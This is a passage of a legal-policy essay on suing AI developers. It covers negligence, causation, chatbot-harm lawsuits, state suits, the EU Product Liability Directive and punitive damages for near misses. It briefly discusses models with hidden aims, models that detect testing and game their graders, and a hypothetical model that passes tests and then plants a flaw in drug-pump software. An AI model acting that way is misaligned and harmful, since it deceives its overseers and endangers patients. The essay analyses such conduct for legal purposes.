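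An engineer who testifies that a safeguard fails after an hour of attempts should have no trouble in court, since anyone can repeat the attempts. An expert who says a model has a hidden aim would struggle. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool found planted aims in 58 percent of runs, but no one knows its error rate for aims that nobody planted. An expert who estimates the chance of a catastrophe has even less evidence to show a judge.

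The screening applies to both sides, so a developer's expert could not easily testify that the model has no hidden aim either. But because the claimant has the burden of proof, the claimant loses if the judge excludes both experts.

Kuhl's social media cases suggest that claimants can put expert testimony about design before a jury. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), the companies tried to exclude most of the testimony by invoking Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from claims over what other people post. Kuhl allowed testimony about how the companies had designed their platforms. Atkins's *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025) reports that in November 2025 she refused to rule for the companies without a trial and sent three cases to juries.

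### Did the model cause the harm?

A claimant must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrong. The claimants in *Daubert* lost on this point when their case returned to the lower court in 1995. Some of their experts were prepared to testify that Bendectin could cause birth defects, but the court required evidence that it had more than doubled the risk.

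The number comes from the balance of probabilities. Let r₀ be the rate of an injury among people who did not use a product, and r₁ the rate among similar people who did. The chance that the product caused a particular user's injury is then roughly:

(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁

This is above one half only if r₁ is more than twice r₀. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people of a certain kind would have a severe mental health crisis without a chatbot, and 15 would with one. The chance that the chatbot caused any one victim's crisis is then 5 in 15, or a third. On these figures alone, every victim would lose, although the company caused a third of the injuries. If 25 in every 100,000 had a crisis with the chatbot, the chance would be 60 percent. Every victim would then win, and the company would also pay for the 40 percent of injuries it did not cause.

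Chatbot cases, unlike drug cases, have a transcript. In the San Francisco case over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, his family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. A jury can read the exchange and judge how it affected him. An expert can also rerun the conversation a thousand times with an extra safeguard switched on and count how often the answers change. But nobody can test whether different answers would have changed what the user did. OpenAI's defence to the Raines' claim depends on this link between answers and actions, because the company says their son's own misuse of ChatGPT caused what happened (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

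Causation is even harder to prove when a user attacks someone else. In April 2026 the law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier without telling the police. A court would have to decide whether the company owed a duty to strangers whom a user might attack, and whether calling the police would have prevented the shooting.

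### What have courts decided?

Courts have said very little about how careful an AI developer must be. The clearest ruling came in a libel case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had generated a false claim for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial on several grounds, including that Walters had not shown negligence. An expert for OpenAI testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. His lawyer argued that a prudent company would not have released a system that makes things up. The judge answered that this would put OpenAI at fault for operating ChatGPT at all, whatever precautions it took.

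Being ahead of the industry would not have been enough for Judge Hand in *The T.J. Hooper*, but Walters gave the court no other standard for judging OpenAI's conduct. The ruling is a bad sign for claimants who want to argue that a developer should not have released a model. But it is one trial judge's view of a false statement that did little damage, so it may carry little weight in a case about a death.

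The court never ruled on reasonable care in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it and several similar cases. The terms were not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

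Settlement makes sense for a company facing many similar cases. Suppose a family has a 40 percent chance of winning $10 million. The case is worth about $4 million to the family, but the company will pay more than that to settle because a loss would encourage every other claimant. Most families cannot afford to refuse, and settling gets them their money sooner. But because no court rules on the case, the next developer does not learn from it what the law requires.

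| Case | What a court has decided | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | No proof of negligence over a false statement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims could proceed; nothing on whether the company was careful | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and the other coordinated ChatGPT cases | No reported decision on duty, defect or causation | Pending in December 2026 |
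| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over a man who killed his mother and then himself | A federal judge refused to pause it while a related state case went ahead | Pending in April 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge cases | None reported | Pending in May 2026 |
| Nine states' suits against OpenAI | None reported | Pending; Florida filed in June 2026 and eight states in October |

### When a state sues

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and many of the same paragraphs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage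 suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had made similar claims in June, and its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

Under most consumer protection laws, a state has to show that a company misled the public, but not that the product injured any particular person. The states can therefore mostly avoid proving individual injury, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

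A deception case is a limited way to set a safety standard because it holds a company only to its own advertising, so a developer that promised nothing would have little to fear. Iowa has gone further by adding a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and a court that rules on it may have to consider how a company should run such tests. But these suits may well end in a settlement, as the states' child safety claims against Meta did. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

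### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. That settles for the EU a question OpenAI is arguing over in San Francisco. A developer is liable for a defective product however careful it was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

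Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. As a company, Hugging Face, for instance, could not have used it against OpenAI.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court can help her:

1. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it knows. European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American ones.
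2. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If technical complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely.
4. The developer can then try to prove the opposite.

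The third step was clearly written for products like frontier models. The Directive's preamble mentions machine learning and says that a claimant shouldn't have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case hard to prove. But she must show that a defect is "likely" before the court will presume one, and the Directive doesn't define the word. This presumption could help claimants a lot in Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact, but it may change very little in Ireland, where the ordinary standard is already the balance of probabilities.

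### Does a published warning defeat the developer's defence?

A developer can escape liability under the Directive if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of this defence, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew or what its competitors did.

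In the English case *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), more than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to show which bags were infected. The judge rejected the defence, holding that once a producer knows a kind of defect exists, it supplies the product at its own risk, even if it cannot find the defect in a particular item. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of an invisible crack.

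Neither ruling binds other EU courts, but if they follow the same reasoning, AI developers will have trouble using the defence, because developers have themselves published research on models that detect when they are being tested and models that learn to produce whatever their graders reward. A developer whose model passed every test and then sabotaged a customer would be in much the same position as the blood service.

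A general warning, such as the statement on extinction, should matter less because it would not help an engineer discover a particular defect. A developer could still rely on the defence for a kind of failure that nobody had described. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, however, it would also have to keep up with the research, because the defence covers only defects that stayed undiscoverable for as long as the product was under the developer's control.

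Developers might also argue that their warnings lower the safety that people are entitled to expect. That argument could succeed against a customer who ignored a specific instruction, but it is weak against a bystander who never agreed to anything. According to the preamble, a warning also cannot make a defective product safe.

The Directive therefore differs from the Texas court's ruling in *Boatland*, which let a company defend itself by showing that nobody sold the switch. Under the Directive, a company that knows of a danger and cannot remove it can still sell the product, but it must pay for the injuries that result.

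### Why leave the standard to courts?

A court examines a failure that has already happened, usually with logs of what the model did, while a legislator writing a safety rule has to imagine how a model will fail. A court can also compensate the victim, whereas a regulator's fine normally goes to the government.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works better than regulation when companies know more than officials about the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them, because the threat of a lawsuit makes companies use that knowledge. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or would probably escape being sued. Frontier developers know more than any agency does, and they can pay for ordinary accidents, so Shavell's reasoning favours leaving much of the regulation of those accidents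 to courts. It favours regulation for catastrophes, where a developer could not pay for all the harm and would probably escape being sued.

Asbestos litigation shows how slowly courts can respond to a hazard. Clarence Borel began handling asbestos insulation in 1936 and died of the effects in 1970. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), 37 years after he started work, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for his widow and held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. Thousands of other claims followed, and in 1982 one of the manufacturers, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy. The trust that took over its asbestos claims has paid about five to ten cents on the dollar for much of its existence.

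The possibility of bankruptcy also makes liability a weaker deterrent. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its next model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to the public is $1 billion. The developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth the money to the public, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them.

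Hindsight also distorts the standard. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked volunteers whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter said yes when the flood was only a possibility. Others saw the same evidence but were also told that the flood had happened, and more than half of them called the city negligent for leaving the precaution out. For this reason, a developer could lose in court over a sensible decision, while a reckless decision that happened to cause no harm will probably look more sensible than it was.

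### Can a court act before the harm?

Judges can also order someone to stop. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked for about three weeks, until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The danger involved one man and one account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

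On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the San Francisco court for a much more ambitious order, which would bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceXSI from building or releasing new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. To show their own loss, they say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

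The nonprofits carry the burden of proof. Their evidence includes past AI cyberattacks and warnings from the companies' leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. But that estimate is about the future of AI in general, and the judge would need evidence about the models these five companies are building now. If she were convinced, she would still have to specify what the companies must show before they could resume, which would mean writing a certification rule without an agency's engineers to help her.

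### Strict liability, insurance and near misses

Some supporters of liability would answer these objections by making developers strictly liable for everything a frontier model does. A court would then no longer have to decide whether the developer was careful. The developer would have to weigh each precaution against the harm it might prevent, using its own information and money. It would also have to consider whether to release the model at all, a question courts rarely ask in negligence cases. American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, but they have not applied it to training or releasing an AI model.

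A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass that year, proposed a narrower rule. A developer would have been liable to people outside the transaction if its model did something that would be negligent or deliberately wrongful if a person did it. Jurors would have judged the model's conduct, which they can assess better than a training run.

Under strict liability, claimants must still prove causation, and a bankrupt company still can't pay them in full. Compulsory insurance could help fund compensation, and an insurer that might have to pay would have good reason to inspect the safeguards and charge more for weak ones. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, a small part of what a very bad accident could cost. AI insurers have no history of catastrophes from which to calculate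 a premium, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Requiring AI companies to carry insurance that nobody would sell would effectively ban them from operating.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that suggest a company was also risking something much worse. A company cannot pay for the worst catastrophes, so courts would make it pay more than compensation for these smaller accidents, even if it had meant no harm.

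In a simplified version, let p be the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and q the chance of a near miss that reveals the risk. To make the company face the full expected loss, the court sets the punitive damages D so that:

q × D = p × L

With the earlier figures, p × L is $1 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 50, D is $50 billion, which a company worth $500 billion can pay. The $200 million safeguard would then be worth buying, as long as it also prevented the near misses.

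Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are obvious candidates, and the idea would give developers a reason to worry about accidents that did little damage. But the jury would have to estimate q as well as p, which METR and Anthropic cannot measure. There is also a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss had done $10 million of damage, a $50 billion punitive award would be 5,000 times the compensation. A legislature could write the formula into a statute to give companies fair notice, but it is far from clear that the Court would accept the formula.

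Weil's scheme also depends on a near miss happening before any catastrophe, because otherwise no court will have had the chance to award the damages beforehand.

### Bills that would make suing easier

Legislators have mostly worked on smaller obstacles. Senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would define AI systems as products and so end the argument over whether they are services. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

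Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and argue that it was careful.

These changes would get more claimants to a jury, but they don't set a level of acceptable risk for the jury to apply, and lawsuits would still begin after the accident.

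### The invented developer in court

Suppose the invented developer releases its model and a hospital uses it to repair the software in its drug pumps. The model plants a flaw, a pump gives a patient an overdose, and she is badly injured.

An American judge would probably let her negligence claim proceed. In discovery she would get the 30,000 clean results and the transcripts in which the model's output mentions that it is being tested. Her expert could run the model on the hospital's task repeatedly. If it planted a similar flaw in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the developer would find it hard to blame a human programmer. If it never did so again, she would need the original logs to show that the flaw came from the model.

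She would then have to show that the developer was careless. Her lawyer would be wise to name a specific omission, such as a separate monitor that would have caught the flaw. If the developer had installed every monitor available, she would have to argue that it should not have released the model, which is the kind of argument that failed in *Walters*.

In Europe the claimant would not have to prove that the developer was careless, because patients are entitled to expect that a pump's software contains no planted flaws. The developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect in advance. Her lawyer would respond with the developer's own transcripts, which show that it had reason to doubt its tests before the release.

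She could probably collect her damages in either place, because a frontier developer can afford to compensate one patient. If the same flaw had disabled the pumps in every hospital that used the model, she and thousands of others would have to share whatever money the company had left.
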